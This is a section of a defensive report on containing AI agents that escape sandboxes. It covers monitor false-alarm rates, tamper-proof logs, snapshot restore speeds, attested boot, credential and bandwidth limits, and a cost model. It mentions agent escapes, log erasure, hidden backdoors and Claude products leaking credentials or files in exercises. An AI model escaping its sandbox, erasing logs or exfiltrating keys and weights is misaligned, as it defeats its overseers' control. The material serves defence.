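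When escape attempts are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose one run in 10,000 includes an escape attempt, and a monitor catches 86 per cent of attempts but also flags 1 per cent of normal runs. In a million runs, it would catch 86 of the 100 attempts and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Even if the monitor flagged just 0.1 per cent of normal runs, only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be genuine.

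Companies already face a similar problem with alerts about their use of AI in general. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that such alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. Only 5.8 per cent were genuine security risks, so an analyst had to review about 17 alerts to find one real risk. People who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss real alerts.

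An operator also needs records that an escaped agent can't erase. Mandiant recommends sending logs to a separate system immediately and raising an alarm if they unexpectedly stop arriving. It also recommends keeping logs longer than the usual 90 days, because intrusions that used one stealthy backdoor lasted 393 days on average. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that independent testers found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents.

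### Restoring a sandbox

The simplest form of restoration is to discard the sandbox after each task and start the next in a new one. For longer tasks, the operator can save snapshots, which are copies of the sandbox at a given moment, and return to an earlier one if something goes wrong.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares how long the DeltaBox system, E2B, CubeSandbox and file copying take to do this with agents that are repairing software. The researchers designed DeltaBox for agents that try one approach, go back and try another, so they were mainly concerned with speed, not security.

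| Method | Time to restore | Restores files | Restores running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 1.86 milliseconds | Yes | Yes |
| Firecracker snapshot | 120 to 700 milliseconds | No | Yes |
| E2B | 425 milliseconds | Yes | Yes |
| CubeSandbox | 644 milliseconds | Yes | Yes |
| Docker: saved image and restart | 1 to 10 seconds | Yes | No |
| Copying files back and repeating the agent's actions | 14.2 seconds | Yes | Only by repeating the actions |

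Some agent software returns to an earlier state by resetting the project's files while its programs keep running. That undoes a bad edit, but it would leave a malicious program running in memory. Restoring the running programs from a snapshot can also bring back an intruder if the operator took the snapshot after the intrusion began. An operator who keeps snapshots for a week and discovers an intrusion 14 days after it began has no clean one left.

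Fast restoration greatly reduces the time lost to false alarms. Restoring E2B sandboxes after the 10,000 false alarms in the example above would take about 71 minutes of computing time. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alarm before acting would need almost 1,700 hours. An operator can therefore let software stop a suspicious sandbox at once and have a person investigate afterwards. Saving a snapshot first, which takes E2B about a second, preserves the evidence.

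Restoration works only if the agent is still inside the sandbox. Each automatic restart also gives the agent another chance to escape, so the operator should stop the task after a few alarms instead of restarting it indefinitely.

### Restoring a host

Once an agent has reached the host, the operator has to rebuild the machine from a trusted image, a stored copy of the operating system and its software. Public measurements of rebuild times are much rarer than those of sandbox restore times. OpenAI took its package server offline on 5 July and needed about two days to rebuild it and resume testing.

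A partial clean-up may miss the intruder. Mandiant found that attackers increasingly hide backdoors in the hypervisor that routinely survive reboots and standard repairs. Ransomware groups also destroy victims' backups. In one case reported by Help Net Security, attackers wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage. Mandiant therefore recommends backups that nobody can alter and a separate environment for checking restored systems before they go back into use.

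Attested boot gives an operator evidence that a rebuilt host started from the intended software. As the host starts, each component computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next, and a security chip records the results. The chip then signs the record, and another machine compares it with the expected values. If somebody has altered the image, the fingerprints won't match, and the other machine can withhold work and passwords from the host.

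A matching fingerprint shows that the host loaded the approved software, but not that the software is secure. An approved kernel with an unfixed flaw still produces the expected fingerprint.

### Harm that restoration can't undo

The table sorts the main harms by whether restoration undoes them and lists what else would limit them.

| Harm | Does restoration undo it? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
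| Altered or deleted files | Yes, if a clean copy survives | Backups that the host can't change |
| Accounts and programs left for later access | Yes, on every machine the operator rebuilds | Attested boot |
| Copied passwords and keys | No, though the operator can cancel them | Credentials kept outside the sandbox; short-lived keys |
| Copied customer data | No | Data kept off the host; limited outbound traffic |
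| Messages sent | No | Approval before sending; limited outbound traffic |
| Attacks on third parties | No | Limited outbound traffic |
| Stolen model weights | No | Limited outbound traffic |

An operator can keep credentials outside the sandbox by having a separate program hold each key and add it to the agent's approved requests, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key. Claude Code would then have had no stored credentials to send away in Anthropic's February exercise. The separate program should run on another machine, because an agent that escapes to the host could otherwise take the key. The agent can still misuse the service while it has access, for example by deleting files it has permission to delete.

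A short-lived key limits how long a thief can use it. In one of Sophos's cases, an attacker used a stolen login token almost a week later to send another wave of deceptive emails. The token still worked because the default lifetime was 90 days. If a key expires after an hour and an agent steals it at a random moment, it works for another 30 minutes on average. A person might issue a few dozen commands in that time, but an agent working at CrowdStrike's estimated rate could issue 750. Short-lived keys therefore work best against agents if they also permit very little.

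Operators can limit outbound traffic by destination or by volume. Limits on destinations make it harder to attack third parties, although they didn't stop Claude Cowork from leaking files through a service it had permission to contact. Limits on volume work best for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions.

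A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 22 hours, less time than DIVD needed to contain its intruders. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, much longer than either median dwell time. Limiting bandwidth would not protect a password, because even a very slow connection can send one almost instantly.

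### Prevention, restoration or both

How much these measures are worth depends on how much of the harm is irreversible. Suppose an operator with no extra protection expects one escape a year, and that each escape would cost $1 million if nobody dealt with it. The comparison below makes three further assumptions:

- Prevention, such as faster patching and stronger isolation, stops 80 per cent of escapes. Cutting the patch gap on an ordinary virtual machine from 14 days to two reduces its exposure to known flaws by roughly 85 per cent, but does nothing about zero-days.
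- Restoration undoes 90 per cent of the reversible harm and none of the irreversible harm.
- Limits on credentials and outbound traffic prevent 80 per cent of the irreversible harm.

If *q* is the irreversible share of the harm, the expected yearly loss with restoration only is

$1,000,000 × [*q* + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)]

Adding prevention multiplies this by 0.2, because only a fifth of the escapes still happen. Adding the limits as well replaces *q* in the brackets with 0.2 × *q* and leaves the other term unchanged.

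| Measures | 10% irreversible | 50% irreversible | 90% irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Prevention only | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Restoration only | $190,000 | $550,000 | $910,000 |
| Prevention and restoration | $38,000 | $110,000 | $182,000 |
| Prevention, restoration and limits | $22,000 | $30,000 | $38,000 |

Restoration alone does better than prevention alone only if less than about 11 per cent of the harm is irreversible. That could be true of an agent working on public code in a sandbox with no passwords, where the worst outcome is a damaged machine. It is unlikely to be true of an agent with access to customer data or model weights. Half of the ransomware cases in Sophos's data included confirmed data theft. That is a share of cases, not losses, but it makes the middle column more plausible than the first for an ordinary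 company.

The result also depends on how well prevention works against a capable agent. If it stops only 20 per cent of escapes, prevention alone leaves a loss of $800,000. With half the harm irreversible, adding restoration reduces this to $440,000, and then adding the limits reduces it to $120,000. The limits become more valuable as the sandbox becomes weaker, because they work even when it fails.

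Multiplying the effects assumes that restoration works equally well after every escape. But an agent that can get past strong prevention may also be better at hiding or at damaging backups. If restoration undoes only 45 per cent of the reversible harm from those escapes, the loss with both prevention and restoration rises from $110,000 to $155,000 in the middle column.
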